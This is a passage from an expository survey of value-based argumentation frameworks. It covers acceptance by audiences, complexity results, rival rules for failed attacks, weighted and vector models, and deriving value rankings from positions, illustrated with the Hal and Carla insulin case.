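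| Values of W, X, Y, Z | Red-first audience accepts | Blue-first audience accepts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| red, red, blue, blue | W, Y | W, Y | W and Y objectively acceptable, X and Z indefensible |
| red, blue, red, blue | W, Y | X, Z | all only subjectively accepted |
| red, blue, blue, blue | W, Y | X, Z | all only subjectively accepted |

When two arguments with one value are followed by two with the other, both chains are even, and the tie in Dung's framework disappears whichever value the audience ranks first. The alternating arrangement has four chains of one argument each, which is why the two audiences in Bench-Capon's 2002 ring about the insulin accepted no argument in common.

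One corollary is that, in any cycle with exactly two values, an audience accepts the odd-numbered arguments of every chain that follows an even chain, the odd-numbered arguments of every chain with the value it prefers, and the even-numbered arguments of the remaining chains. An odd cycle with two values therefore always contains at least one objectively acceptable argument, one that every audience accepts. The chains alternate between the two values, so there is an even number of them. If every chain had an odd number of arguments, the total would be even, so at least one chain must be even. The first argument of the next chain is then objectively acceptable. In Dung's framework, by contrast, no argument in an odd cycle on its own is acceptable.

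In a ring of seven arguments with three values, each attacking the next, two blue arguments lead to three red ones, those to two green ones, and those back to the blue. The first and third red arguments are objectively acceptable. The first blue argument is only subjectively acceptable, because the even green chain before it follows an odd red one. An audience rejects it if it ranks red first, green second and blue last, because the third red argument then defeats the first green one, and the second green one survives to defeat the blue. Bench-Capon gives the order as green, red, blue, which looks like a slip, since red's attack on green would then fail and the first blue argument would stand. The other five rankings all lead to acceptance. Two people who both rank blue above green can therefore agree on this argument even if they disagree about where red belongs, and Bench-Capon counts this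 as a position between objective and subjective acceptance.

Most real disputes contain arguments with several attackers, and the parity theorem does not apply to them directly. It is still easy to work out whether an audience that ranks x's value highest accepts x. For this audience, arguments with other values cannot defeat those that share x's value, so the usual procedure only has to be run on the arguments that share it. If this audience accepts x, then x isn't indefensible, and if it rejects x, then x isn't objectively acceptable. Finding out whether other audiences agree can require checking many lines of argument at once, because a ranking that removes one attacker of x may also remove the argument that defended x against another.

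### When the facts are in dispute

G gave both audiences a reason to accept that Hal was justified, but an opponent can dispute it.

- H (fact): Carla does not have ample insulin. H attacks G, and G attacks H.

Since both arguments serve fact, each audience now has two preferred extensions.

| Ranking, with fact always on top | If the audience believes G | If the audience believes H |
|---|---|---|
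| life above property | A, B, D, G | B, D, E, F, H |
| property above life | A, C, E, G | A, C, E, H |

Bench-Capon gives {H, F, D, B} as the set for the life-first audience that believes H. This omits E, the argument that poverty is no defence for theft, which belongs in the set by his own definitions. Only A attacks E, and F defeats A. E's attack on D fails because life ranks above property, so adding E causes no conflict, and the printed set is not the largest admissible one. The other three sets are correct.

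The correction matters when sorting the arguments. Bench-Capon sorts them by combining the two ways audiences can differ, in how they rank values and in which factual claim they believe.

- An argument is objectively acceptable in the *sceptical* sense if every ranking accepts it whichever factual claim is true. No argument in this graph qualifies.
- It is objectively acceptable in the *credulous* sense if every ranking accepts it once the facts go one particular way. A qualifies if G is true. E qualifies if H is true, which the misprint hides. G and H qualify trivially.
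- It is subjectively acceptable in the sceptical sense if some ranking accepts it whichever factual claim is true. B and D qualify for people who put life first, and A, C and E for people who put property first.
- It is subjectively acceptable in the credulous sense if it appears in at least one preferred extension. All eight arguments qualify, and for F this is the only status it has.

Someone who denies that Hal was justified must therefore both believe that Carla was short of insulin and put life above property. Bench-Capon lets the person being persuaded settle the factual dispute however they like, so only sceptical objective acceptance will persuade a determined opponent. That is why people who tell the story stipulate that Hal checked Carla's supply first, and why Bench-Capon recommends settling factual disputes before arguing about values.

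The agreement on E is weak. Those who put life first accept E only because F has defeated A, its one attacker, and they also accept D, which E attacks. In the model, G and H are also equally available choices. If Hal has looked in the fridge and counted the vials, H is much less likely than G, but the graph does not show this. Each further factual dispute of this kind, if independent of the others, doubles the number of positions for each ranking of the values, so three disputes give eight positions per ranking.

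### How hard the question is in general

Computing which arguments one audience accepts is easy. The obvious way to check all audiences is to repeat the procedure for each ranking of the values. Two values have 2 rankings, but ten have 3,628,800. Bench-Capon expected this not to matter much, because many disputes are essentially clashes between two principles. He also noted that the procedure can stop as soon as two rankings give different results for an argument, because the argument is then only subjectively accepted. But confirming that an argument is objectively acceptable requires ruling out any audience that rejects it.

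Dunne and Bench-Capon proved that deciding whether an argument is subjectively acceptable is NP-complete. If someone supplies a ranking under which people would accept the argument, anyone can check it quickly, but finding such a ranking can be hard. NP contains all problems whose "yes" answers can be checked quickly in this way, and an NP-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them. Most computer scientists think that no method solves every case of such a problem quickly, so a shortcut that works for every graph is unlikely. Deciding whether an argument is objectively acceptable is coNP-complete. One ranking under which people would not accept the argument is enough to prove a "no", but nobody knows a way to give a short proof of every "yes".

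Dunne and Bench-Capon prove the first result by turning 3-SAT, a well-known hard puzzle, into a value-based framework. 3-SAT gives a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is true, or z is false" and asks whether some assignment of true and false meets all of them. For each variable, they build a ring of four arguments whose values alternate between one called positive and one called negative. An audience accepts one pair of arguments in the ring if it ranks the positive value higher and the other pair if it ranks the negative value higher, so its ranking works like setting the variable to true or false. Each condition becomes an argument that attacks a final argument Φ, and the rings' arguments attack the conditions that they satisfy. An audience accepts Φ exactly when its ranking corresponds to an assignment that meets every condition, so a fast test for subjective acceptance would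 also solve 3-SAT fast. For objective acceptance, they add one more argument, which only Φ attacks. Every audience accepts this argument exactly when no assignment meets every condition.

In the same paper, Dunne and Bench-Capon ask which comparisons of values determine whether an argument is accepted. A pair of values v and w is *critical* for an argument x if some audience that ranks v above w accepts x, but no audience that ranks w above v does. A lawyer might want to know this when jurisdictions rank the same values differently. Showing that a pair is critical requires both finding an audience of the first kind that accepts x and proving that no audience of the second kind does. They show that this problem belongs to a class thought to be harder than deciding either kind of acceptance alone.

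Dunne's *Tractability in Value-based Argumentation* reports that both questions stay as hard when the attacks form a binary tree (no cycles, and every argument has at most two attackers), even if at most three arguments share any one value. Such a tree would be trivial in Dung's framework, so the difficulty comes from the rankings of values. Dunne therefore looks at how the values are connected. In his *value graph*, each value is a point, and an arrow goes from v to w if some argument serving v attacks an argument serving w. When the value graph is a tree, most differences between rankings have no effect. One of his examples has six values. Attacks reach the value of interest along three branches, one with three values in a row and two with a single value each. On the long branch, influence can stop at any of three places or get all the way through, which gives four possibilities. Each short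 branch gives two, so there are 16 cases to check instead of 720. When the values lie along a single line, the number of cases grows slowly enough for the method to stay fast however many values there are. For broader classes, Dunne's bound grows at worst like 2 to the power of the number of values. For 20 values that is about a million, compared with more than two quintillion rankings.

Kim, Ordyniak and Szeider (2011), in *Algorithms and Complexity Results for Persuasive Argumentation*, look instead at how many arguments share a value. Their example, about a city development project, has six arguments and three values. Arguments a and b concern sustainability, c and d concern economics, and e and f concern traffic. Argument b attacks a, d attacks b, c attacks d, f attacks c, and a attacks both d and e.

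Kim and colleagues use a game between a proponent and an opponent to test whether any audience accepts a. The proponent asserts a, and the opponent replies with b, the other sustainability argument, which attacks it. The proponent answers with d, which defeats b if economics ranks above sustainability. The opponent replies with c, the other economic argument, and the proponent answers with f, which defeats c if traffic ranks above economics. The only argument left to the opponent is e, which attacks nothing, so the proponent wins. So an audience that ranks traffic first, economics second and sustainability last accepts a. Of the six possible rankings, only this one leads an audience to accept a.

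This audience also ranks traffic above sustainability, so a's attack on e fails for it. Every audience therefore accepts e, even though a attacks it. Dung's framework would accept only f.

With at most two arguments per value, the opponent never has a choice of reply, but the proponent may have several, and a bad choice can block a later one. Kim and colleagues prove that these choices keep the problem NP-hard even if only one attack in the graph joins arguments with the same value, which refuted two conjectures of Dunne's. The problem becomes easy if the arguments can also be split into two groups with no attacks inside either group, because the proponent's arguments then all lie in one group and can't attack each other.

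Their other positive result uses a graph that joins two arguments if one attacks the other or if they share a value. If this graph is close enough to a tree, as measured by its treewidth, both questions can be answered in time proportional to the size of the graph. They derive the method from a general theorem and say it leaves much room for improvement, so it isn't a practical program. It also helps only when few arguments share a value, because arguments with the same value are all joined to each other, and a large group joined this way is far from a tree. A political debate with two values and fifty arguments therefore falls outside this class, but it needs only two runs of the ordinary procedure. Disputes are hard only when they involve many values, but they can be hard even when the attacks are simple and each value has few arguments.

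Tests on random graphs give some idea of how often hard cases turn up. Nofal and colleagues wrote a program that takes each value in turn as the highest, drops the attacks this makes irrelevant, and ranks further values only if the status of the argument is still open. On 428 random graphs with nine values, it checked an average of about six rankings and took about a tenth of a second per graph, while the exhaustive method checked 362,880 rankings and took 46 seconds. On larger random graphs with 15 values, it checked an average of 83. Nofal and colleagues acknowledge that the average amount of work still seems to grow exponentially as values are added. Random graphs also may not look much like real debates. Dunne's *Propositional Encodings of Value-based Argumentation Questions* instead translates the question into a logical formula, so that one can use highly tuned programs for satisfiability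 problems such as 3-SAT.

### What a proof about a graph cannot show

All of these results assume that somebody has already listed the arguments, decided which attack which, labelled each with a value and chosen the audiences in P. A proof that an argument is objectively acceptable therefore applies only to the framework those choices define.

The status of the claim that Hal endangers Carla depends on which attacks are drawn. In Dunne and Bench-Capon's four-argument graph, the claim is indefensible. They judge that an immediate threat to one life overrides a potential threat to another, so they draw an attack from necessity to danger and none in the other direction. In Bench-Capon's six-argument graph of 2003, for everyone who puts life first, nearly the same claim, F, defeats the argument that Hal was justified. Both results are calculated correctly, but whoever drew each graph had already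 decided the moral question of whether a potential threat to Carla should count against Hal's certain death.

Acceptance also depends on the value labels. If B in the first example served red instead of blue, A's attack on it would succeed for every audience, and C would change from only subjectively acceptable to objectively acceptable, even though the arguments and attacks stayed the same.

The choice of audiences can have a similar effect. Hal's justification is objectively acceptable once G is in the graph and nobody disputes it, but only because P excludes anyone who ranks life above both fact and property. Excluding such wishful thinkers is reasonable, but it would be less reasonable to exclude people who put property first and then claim that all audiences agree. If P contained only one complete ranking, every argument would be either objectively acceptable or indefensible, and the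 model would no longer represent the disagreement that still existed among people.

An argument that nothing attacks is always objectively acceptable, so a weak argument can have that status only because nobody has thought of an objection. If someone raised an unanswered objection that served a different value, the argument would become only subjectively acceptable. If the objection served the same value, the argument would become indefensible.

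## Rival accounts of a failed attack and of arguments with several values

Bench-Capon's definition drops an attack that fails and gives every argument exactly one value. Other researchers have disputed both choices, and the theorems about acceptance by every audience depend on both.

### One ordering on the arguments themselves

Amgoud and Cayrol let preferences decide whether an attack succeeds before Bench-Capon did. In *On the Acceptability of Arguments in Preference-based Argumentation* (1998) and *A Reasoning Model Based on the Production of Acceptable Arguments* (2002), they looked for a way to reason from uncertain and contradictory information. Their *preference-based argumentation framework* has a set of arguments, an attack relation and a single ordering on the arguments. Defeat works as in a VAF, except that the ordering compares the arguments instead of their values. The ordering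 can be based on anything, such as how certain the premises are or how specific the evidence is.

*Preference-based argumentation* (Kaci and van der Torre, 2008) uses the example of deciding whether to watch a football final on television. Two arguments favour watching: Barcelona has not been in the final for six years, and friends will want to discuss the game tomorrow. Two oppose it: there is an exam tomorrow, and three evenings of television in a row are enough. Each argument for watching and each argument against it attack each other. If the exam argument ranks highest and the other three rank equally, the exam argument defeats both arguments for watching, and neither defeats it. By itself, the argument about too much television would only tie with those two, but once the exam argument has defeated them, both arguments against watching are accepted.

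Kaci and van der Torre prove that preference-based frameworks and VAFs are equivalent when there is only one audience. To turn a preference-based framework into a VAF, one gives each argument its own value (or gives arguments of equal rank the same value) and ranks the values in the same order as the arguments. Apart from the names of the values, there is only one way to do this.

Preference-based and value-based frameworks no longer match when there are several audiences. A preference-based framework has only one ordering, so it has no counterpart to acceptance by every audience or by some. Considering every possible ordering of the arguments would remove most of the agreement between audiences. In Bench-Capon's ring, for example, A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. A serves red, while B and C serve blue, and every audience that has ranked the two values accepts A. If the three arguments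 had three different values, an audience could rank C's value first, B's second and A's last. B's attack on C would then fail, and C would defeat A. When arguments share values, an audience that puts life above property for one pair of arguments has to do so for all of them.

### Accepting two arguments that contradict each other

Amgoud later argued against the rule that she and Cayrol had proposed. She and Srdjan Vesic pointed out that dropping a failed attack also drops the information that the two arguments conflict. In their example from *Repairing Preference-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2009), an expert tells someone who wants to buy a violin that it is expensive because Stradivari made it. The buyer's three-year-old son says that Stradivari did not make it. The son's argument attacks the expert's, and nothing attacks the son's, so Dung's framework accepts the son's argument and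 rejects the expert's. If the expert is ranked above the child, the attack fails. Nothing then defeats either argument, and a reasoner who follows the rule accepts both that Stradivari made the violin and that he did not.

Amgoud and Vesic (2014), in *Rich preference-based argumentation frameworks*, add a second child, who says that the violin is very solid because Stradivari made it. The first child replies that the violin is not interesting, since it is not solid. The first child's claim that Stradivari didn't make it attacks the second child's argument, which attacks the first child's reply. Once the failed attack on the expert is dropped, the accepted arguments are the expert's and both of the first child's. The first child's claim is too weak to defeat the expert's argument, but it still defeats the second child's. Amgoud and Vesic think this makes matters worse, because a bad argument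 defends another one.

Amgoud and Vesic find the same fault when arguments are built from logical formulas. Take the statements "Stradivari made this violin", "if he made it, it is more than 250 years old" and "it is not that old". Any two are consistent, but all three together are not. The last two give an argument that Stradivari did not make the violin, which attacks every argument that relies on his having made it. If we are surest of the first statement and so drop the attack on it, all three statements can be accepted together, along with the conclusion that Stradivari did not make the violin. Amgoud and Vesic propose reversing the attack instead, so that the surest statement defeats the argument against it. A reasoner can then accept that statement with either of the other two, but not both.

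The violin example has a weakness when applied to Bench-Capon's model. Amgoud and Vesic turn it into a VAF by using "expert" and "child" as the two values, but neither is a good that an argument promotes. Both arguments concern who made the violin, so Bench-Capon would give both the value "fact". An attack between two arguments with the same value always succeeds, so no audience would accept both. The child's argument would win, or the two would tie if the expert's argument also attacked it. The VAF would avoid the contradiction, but it could not record that the expert is more reliable.

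The objection is stronger against an attack between arguments with different values. Sarah accepted the arguments for both a holiday and a new car, though she can't have both, until the graph had arrows in both directions. Amgoud and Vesic prove that when every attack goes both ways, dropping failed attacks and reversing them give the same result. But they do not think drawing every attack both ways is a general solution. No two of the three statements about the violin contradict each other, so the three would form a set without conflict. Each could answer an attack on it by attacking back, so a reasoner could again accept an inconsistent set.

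### Four rules for a failed attack

*Preference in Abstract Argumentation* (Kaci, van der Torre and Villata, 2018) compares four rules for the case where a attacks b, b does not attack a, and the ordering places b above a.

- *Deletion* removes the attack. Neither argument defeats the other, so a reasoner accepts both. Amgoud and Cayrol use this rule, and so does Bench-Capon.
- *Reversal* turns the attack around. Now b defeats a, and a reasoner accepts only b. This is Amgoud and Vesic's rule.
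- *Keeping* ignores the preference, because the attack goes only one way. So a defeats b, and a reasoner accepts only a.
- The *combined* rule keeps the attack and adds the reversed one. Each argument defeats the other, so a reasoner can accept either a or b, but not both.

If a and b attack each other, all four rules remove a's attack on b, so b wins. The rules therefore differ only when one argument attacks the other without being attacked back.

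Kaci and colleagues introduced the keeping rule because reversal can give too much power to the preferred argument. In their example, a parent forbids a child to watch television on a weekday evening because the child has classes, and the child replies that the classes have been cancelled. Even someone who usually ranks a parent's arguments above a child's should not conclude that the classes are taking place, so the parent needs a new argument. A VAF gives the right answer here without the keeping rule, because the child's reply states a fact and facts rank first.

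Keeping the attack gives worse results for conflicts over values. The table applies the four rules to the first four arguments about Hal and Carla. Argument A is that Hal may take the insulin to save his life, B is that infringing Carla's property rights is wrong, C is that paying her remedies the infringement, and D is that he may take the insulin even if he is too poor to pay. Each argument after A attacks only the one before it.

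| Rule | Life-first audience accepts | Property-first audience accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | A, B, D | A, C, D |
| Reversal | A, D | A, C |
| Keeping | B, D | B, D |
| Combined | A and D, or B and D | A and C, or B and D |

If every one-way attack is kept, the ranking of values makes no difference, and both audiences conclude that Hal was not justified. Under the combined rule, neither audience can decide whether he was. With either deletion or reversal, both audiences conclude that he was justified, and only people who put property first say that he must pay. Deletion and reversal differ over the arguments that lose. With deletion, people who put life first still accept that infringing Carla's property rights is wrong, even though they conclude that Hal was justified, whereas with reversal they reject that claim.

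The choice between deletion and reversal can also change which arguments every audience accepts. In the ring where A serves red and B and C serve blue, both audiences accept A under deletion. Under reversal, the red-first audience accepts only A, and the blue-first audience accepts only B. A is then no longer objectively acceptable, and C, which the red-first audience accepts under deletion, becomes indefensible. The ring is therefore a counterexample, under reversal, to Bench-Capon's theorem that a ring with an odd number of arguments and exactly two values always contains an argument that every audience accepts.

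Kaci and colleagues also test the rules against six general principles. One is that no accepted set should contain two arguments if one attacks the other. Every rule except deletion satisfies it. Another is that adding preferences should never remove an argument that was already accepted in every extension. They have in mind a program that asks a user for preferences one at a time and should not have to take back its earlier conclusions. Reversal and the combined rule violate this principle even when there are only two arguments and a attacks b, because a is accepted until the user prefers b, and afterwards it either loses or only ties. Kaci and colleagues list deletion as satisfying the principle for the *grounded extension*, the cautious set that Bench-Capon's EXTEND procedure builds up from undefeated arguments, but this seems to be a mistake. In Bench-Capon's smallest example, A attacks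 B and B attacks C, so the grounded extension without preferences contains A and C. If B outranks A, deletion removes A's attack on B, and the grounded extension then contains A and B but not C.

Their keeping rule does better on this principle, and they recommend it to anyone who wants both properties. It's not obvious that a model of value disputes should have the second, because if someone tells us that she puts property above life, we should be ready to withdraw earlier conclusions.

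Kaci and colleagues also describe a method that leaves the attacks unchanged, computes Dung's extensions, and then uses the preferences to choose the best of them. Amgoud and Vesic combine this with reversal. In their example, a attacks b, b attacks c, c attacks d and d attacks a, and someone prefers a to b and c to d. No argument attacks one that this person prefers to it, so neither deletion nor reversal changes anything, and the positions {a, c} and {b, d} both remain. But each member of {b, d} is worse than some member of {a, c}, so it seems reasonable to choose {a, c}. If the preferences rank all the arguments without ties, there is no need to choose between positions, because reversal always leaves exactly one.

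Researchers have not settled on one rule. *ABA+* (2016), a system that builds arguments from rules and assumptions, uses reversal. It reports that most approaches discard the attack, and it attributes the number of competing proposals to a lack of consensus. *Preference in Abstract Argumentation*, a later chapter with the same title as the comparison by Kaci and colleagues, tests the four rules against ten principles.

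### When both arguments can have force

A defender of deletion can reply that accepting an argument about what to do is different from believing a statement. The academics who wanted more money for universities accepted the argument about higher taxes as a reason against their proposal, though a weaker one than their own. Reversal would require them to reject it, as if it were no reason at all.

This reply works when the two arguments are reasons for and against the same act, and accepting an argument means only that its reason counts. People often reason this way. They keep a promise and regret what they gave up to keep it, and the regret would be strange if what they gave up no longer mattered.

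Accepting both arguments when an attack fails doesn't work if they make contradictory factual claims, because at most one of the claims can be true. Bench-Capon's model handles this case as long as both arguments are labelled "fact". Accepting both also doesn't work when it means doing two incompatible things, which is why Sarah's graph needs an arrow in each direction. An audience can't rank each of two values above the other, so at least one of the two attacks succeeds.

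Attacks that rely on a factual claim are hard to handle when the arguments involved are labelled with values other than fact. In Bench-Capon's 2002 graph of the insulin case, for example, people who put life first accept both that Hal must replace the insulin and that taking it endangers Carla, even though the first argument was supposed to answer the second. Adding a separate factual argument that the replacement will arrive in time avoids this, but whoever draws the graph has to notice that it is needed.

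Another solution is to let preferences decide only some kinds of attack. Amgoud and Vesic describe a system by Sanjay Modgil and Henry Prakken in which preferences can block an attack on a conclusion, but an attack on the step from a reason to its conclusion always succeeds. Amgoud and Vesic consider this a limitation, because a weak argument can then defeat a strong one. The rule seems right for disputes about values, since a preference for enterprise cannot justify a tax cut that would not promote it.

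### Arguments that promote several values

The other disputed choice is to give each argument a single value. An argument for a new hospital may appeal to both life and equality, but Bench-Capon's function val assigns it only one. Kaci and van der Torre replace val with a function that assigns to each value the set of arguments that promote it, so an argument can promote several values or none.

This makes it unclear what a ranking of values implies for the arguments. Suppose that A promotes red, B promotes both red and blue, and they attack each other. An audience that ranks red above blue might prefer B because it promotes both values, or rank the two level because both promote red. Kaci and van der Torre point out that "v is preferred to w" is now a statement about two sets of arguments, and it can mean at least three things:

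- every argument for v is better than every argument for w;
- at least one argument for v is better than every argument for w;
- every argument for v is better than at least one argument for w.

Bench-Capon's model uses the strictest reading of a preference for value v over value w, that every argument for v is better than every argument for w. This reading is impossible if one argument promotes both values, since that argument would have to be better than itself. Weaker readings can allow such an argument, but they do not determine a complete ordering of the arguments. Kaci and van der Torre therefore add a default, by which an optimistic reasoner places each argument as high as the stated preferences allow and a pessimistic reasoner places it as low as they allow.

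When nobody has said how a value ranks, the default ranking can decide whether an argument promoting it is accepted. Suppose argument A promotes life, B promotes property and C promotes privacy, and B and C attack each other. Someone says only that life matters more than property. An optimistic reasoner ranks A and C above B, so C defeats B, and A and C are accepted. A pessimistic reasoner ranks A above B and C, which are level, so B and C defeat each other and only A is certain to be accepted.

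In the football example, the arguments were ordered by three such preferences: health over short-term pleasure, education over enjoyment, and being sociable over being alone. With the optimistic default, the argument about the exam, which promotes education, is at the top. "Children must go to school" also promotes education but is at the bottom, because Kaci and van der Torre label it with short-term pleasure as well. Two arguments for the same value can therefore have very different ranks.

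Bodanza and Freidin define a simpler rule for the same problem. If A attacks B, A defeats B unless B promotes some value that the audience prefers to every value A promotes. When the audience's ranking of values is complete, an argument's strength depends only on the highest-ranked value it promotes. For an audience that ranks life above enterprise, an argument that promotes life ties with one that promotes both.

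### Weights, vectors and thresholds

Bodanza and Freidin also define a rule that lets smaller considerations add up. An audience gives each value v a degree of importance, and each argument X promotes v to some degree v(X). The strength of the argument is the sum

strength(X) = Σ v(X) × importance(v),

taken over all the values. A defeats B if A attacks B and B is not stronger than A. If every argument promotes one value to the same degree, this gives the same defeats as a ranking.

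When an argument can promote several values, ranking the values and weighting them can lead to different winners. Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its high street to cars. One argument is that closing it would save lives. The other is that keeping it open would help the shops and people who can't walk far, so it promotes enterprise and equality. The two arguments attack each other. A voter gives life an importance of 0.5, enterprise 0.4 and equality 0.3, and thinks each argument promotes its values fully.

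The argument for closing the street wins under the ordering rule because the voter ranks life above both of the other argument's values. Under the weighted rule, it loses to the argument for keeping the street open, because its strength is 0.5 and the other's is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If the voter gave life an importance of 0.8 instead of 0.5, her ranking would not change, but the argument for closing the street would win under both rules.

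The weighted rule therefore needs more information than the ordering rule. It's fairly easy to say that life matters more than enterprise, but much harder to say how many times more. Adding up values also gives an advantage to whoever divides them most finely. An advocate for the shops could strengthen their case by listing "jobs" and "local character" next to enterprise, without offering a new reason. The ordering rule avoids this problem, but under it no number of lesser values can outweigh a greater one, however little the greater one is at stake.

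Baroni, Fellin and colleagues, in *A Vector-Based Extension of Value-Based Argumentation for Public Interest Communication* (2024), combine the values differently, in a model meant for public campaigns such as one for eating less meat. Each argument has a vector, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 measuring how strongly it relies on each of 20 values, and each audience has a vector measuring how much it cares about them. To get an argument's impact on an audience, one multiplies the two numbers for each value, squares the products, averages them and takes the square root. An attack succeeds if the attacker's impact is at least as great as its target's. Squaring gives one strong appeal more weight than several weak ones. In the high street example, the sum of squares for enterprise and equality is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, the square of 0.5. This rule therefore produces a tie, whereas the ordering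 favours closing the street and the weighted sum favours keeping it open.

Their example shows that small differences in impact can decide whether an audience accepts an argument. The campaign argues that eating less meat improves health. The objection is that a vegan diet may be unhealthy, and the reply is that many nutrition experts say it can be healthy. The health argument and the objection appeal to the same values, so they defeat each other. For one audience, the reply has an impact of 0.196 and the objection 0.190, so the reply defeats the objection and the audience accepts the health argument. For the other audience, the figures are 0.172 and 0.176, so the reply does not defeat the objection, and the health argument remains tied with it. It would be very hard to measure people's values precisely enough to detect a difference of 0.004. Baroni and colleagues stress that they chose the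 numbers only for illustration and that evidence will be needed to choose among impact measures.

Wallner, Wyner and Zurek, in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* (2024), apply thresholds before building an argument graph. Each person scores a proposition on each value and sets a minimum score for each value. A proposition that falls below any minimum drops out of that person's arguments, however well it scores on the other values. In one of their examples, two people give a proposition the same score of 2 on some value. The person whose minimum is 1 is willing to argue from the proposition, while the person whose minimum is 3 drops it and adopts its negation as a premise.

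Unlike a VAF, this model represents the fact that people with different values often bring different arguments to a debate. But adopting the negation of a proposition because the proposition offends one's values looks a lot like the wishful thinking that Bench-Capon excluded by ranking facts first. Wallner and colleagues limit the problem by exempting premises that nobody may dispute. For everything else, the model is better as a description of how people argue than as an account of how they should.

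### Strength that depends on more than values

Bench-Capon himself now thinks that describing audiences only by their values is too simple. In *Audiences and Argument Strength* (2021), he argues that a single ordering can't capture an argument's strength when it has several potential audiences. Some people respect Ludwig Wittgenstein's authority and others Ayn Rand's, so they disagree about which appeal to authority is stronger. People who dislike risk prefer certain progress on a lesser value to uncertain progress on a greater one. People who dislike losses would rather avoid harm to a lesser value than promote a greater one.

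These considerations have no fixed order of importance either. Bench-Capon's example is *Furman v. Georgia*, a US Supreme Court case about the death penalty in which all nine justices wrote opinions. Justice Marshall concluded that precedent should give way to changing values, while Chief Justice Burger argued that the Court should follow its earlier decision whatever the values involved. A model that only ranks values can't represent Burger's position.

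He grants that one could combine values, authority, risk and loss into a single set of weights. But the weights would apply only to one audience in one situation, since people often reorder their values and feel luckier on some days than on others. He therefore thinks strength has to be worked out afresh for each conflict. This counts against the weighted models at least as much as against his own. He still considers VAFs an improvement on preference-based frameworks because they can represent many audiences at once.

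If he is right, an argument accepted under every ranking of the values may still not be accepted by everybody. In the insulin case, people who put property first accept that Hal was justified because C, the argument that he can pay for the insulin, defeats B, the argument that taking it was wrong. Both arguments serve property, so in a VAF this attack succeeds for every audience. But someone who puts property first might trust the lawyer who put forward B more than the one who put forward C. For that person the attack could fail, and they would then accept B and reject the claim that Hal was justified.

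## Where the ranking of values comes from

The models described so far need a ranking of values, or a set of weights, before anyone can work out which arguments an audience accepts. People seldom have one when a debate begins. Searle thinks preferences are "typically the product of practical reasoning", so a theory of how people decide what to do can't simply start from them. A voter who has never compared equality with enterprise may find out which she cares about more only when she has to choose between them in a budget.

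Researchers have looked for the ranking in the position a person defends, in further arguments about priorities, in the combined rankings of a group, and in the circumstances of the decision.

### Reading the ranking off a position

Bench-Capon, Doutre and Dunne (2007), in *Audiences in argumentation frameworks*, start from the arguments a person wants to defend and work back to the ranking. They describe a politician who thinks that promising higher taxes would lose votes. She has to leave every argument for a tax rise out of her manifesto, but she wants to include the arguments for her main policies. They ask which rankings of values would allow her to hold that set of arguments.

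Any such ranking must meet two conditions. First, if one chosen argument attacks another, the attack must fail, so the ranking must place the attacked argument's value above the attacker's. No ranking can do this if the two arguments share a value, or if the chosen arguments together require contradictory orderings, such as life above property and property above life. Second, every argument left out must lose to a chosen one, because otherwise the audience would accept it as well.

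Three arguments form a ring in which A attacks B, B attacks C and C attacks A. A serves the value red, and B and C serve blue. Someone who wants to hold exactly A and B has to rank blue above red, so that A's attack on B fails and B defeats C. Someone who wants to hold A and C has to rank red above blue. Nobody can hold B and C together, because B's attack on C succeeds under every ranking.

The published algorithm skips part of the second test. If an excluded argument shares a value with a chosen one, the algorithm looks for a chosen argument that could defeat it but doesn't record the ranking this requires. In the chain where A attacks B and B attacks C, with the same values as before, it reports that every audience accepts exactly A and C, but the blue-first audience accepts A and B. One can fix this by building the ranking from the top down, adding a value only when the values that must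 outrank it are already in place and every excluded argument with that value has a chosen attacker whose value ranks at least as high. The corrected method is still fast. Deciding whether any audience accepts a single argument is NP-complete, but testing a whole set is much easier because the set already contains the arguments that defend one another.

Most people know only some of the arguments they want to accept. Bench-Capon and colleagues therefore sort the arguments into desired, optional and rejected ones. A *position* contains all the desired arguments and any optional ones needed to defend them, and it must be acceptable to at least one audience. A lawyer, for example, has to accept the arguments that win her case and the well-established precedents, and reject whatever would decide the case for the other side. Weaker precedents are optional. With this method she can work out which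 of those she needs and which values the court would have to prefer.

A proponent and an opponent build the position in a dialogue. The opponent names an argument that defeats a member of the position, and the proponent tries these replies in order:

1. Add an optional argument that is sure to defeat the attacker and conflicts with nothing in the position.
2. Declare a ranking under which the attack fails.
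3. Add an optional argument and declare the ranking it needs to be sure of defeating the attacker.
4. Add an optional argument that clashes with the position, and declare further rankings that remove the clash.

This order keeps commitments small, because every added argument may need defending and every declared ranking limits later replies. Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that if the proponent wins, some audience can hold the resulting position, and that if such a position exists, some dialogue leads to it.

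They apply this to Hal and Carla with four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's wealth and Carla's wealth. Suppose both have money and want a shared position in which Hal takes the insulin to save his life and compensates Carla to protect hers. The opponent objects that taking the insulin would cost Carla money, so the proponent has to rank Hal's life above Carla's wealth. The opponent then objects that compensation would cost Hal money, so the proponent has to rank Carla's life above Hal's wealth. The opponent has no further objections. The shared position fixes these two rankings and leaves open whose life matters more.

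If Hal wants to keep his money too, he can argue that Carla should buy her own replacement. To defend this, he has to rank his life above her wealth and his wealth above hers. He has to accept the second ranking even if he has never stated it.

The method also gives an account of why Coleman and Christie disagree about whether Hal should take the insulin if he has no money. Coleman thinks he should not. Defending that requires ranking Carla's life above Hal's wealth and assuming that Carla has no money. Christie thinks he should, which requires ranking Hal's life above Carla's wealth and assuming that Carla can afford a replacement. Bench-Capon and colleagues conclude that Coleman would favour Carla if he had to choose, and Christie would favour Hal. But the two rankings are compatible. Someone who puts Carla's life first, then Hal's life, then Carla's wealth and then Hal's can agree with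 Coleman if Carla is poor and with Christie if she isn't. On this graph, Coleman and Christie may disagree only about whether Carla can afford a replacement.

A position rules out some rankings but often leaves more than one possible. A more serious weakness is that the person chooses the conclusion first and the ranking afterwards. This shows what Hal must believe to keep his money, but gives Carla no reason to agree. Hal still has to apply the ranking consistently, though.

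The dialogue can also force the proponent to rank values when the ranking doesn't affect whether her argument is accepted. In the ring, both audiences accept A. Yet when the opponent attacks A with C, the proponent must either rank red above blue, so that the attack fails, or use B to defeat C and rank blue above red, so that A doesn't defeat B.

### Arguing about the ranking

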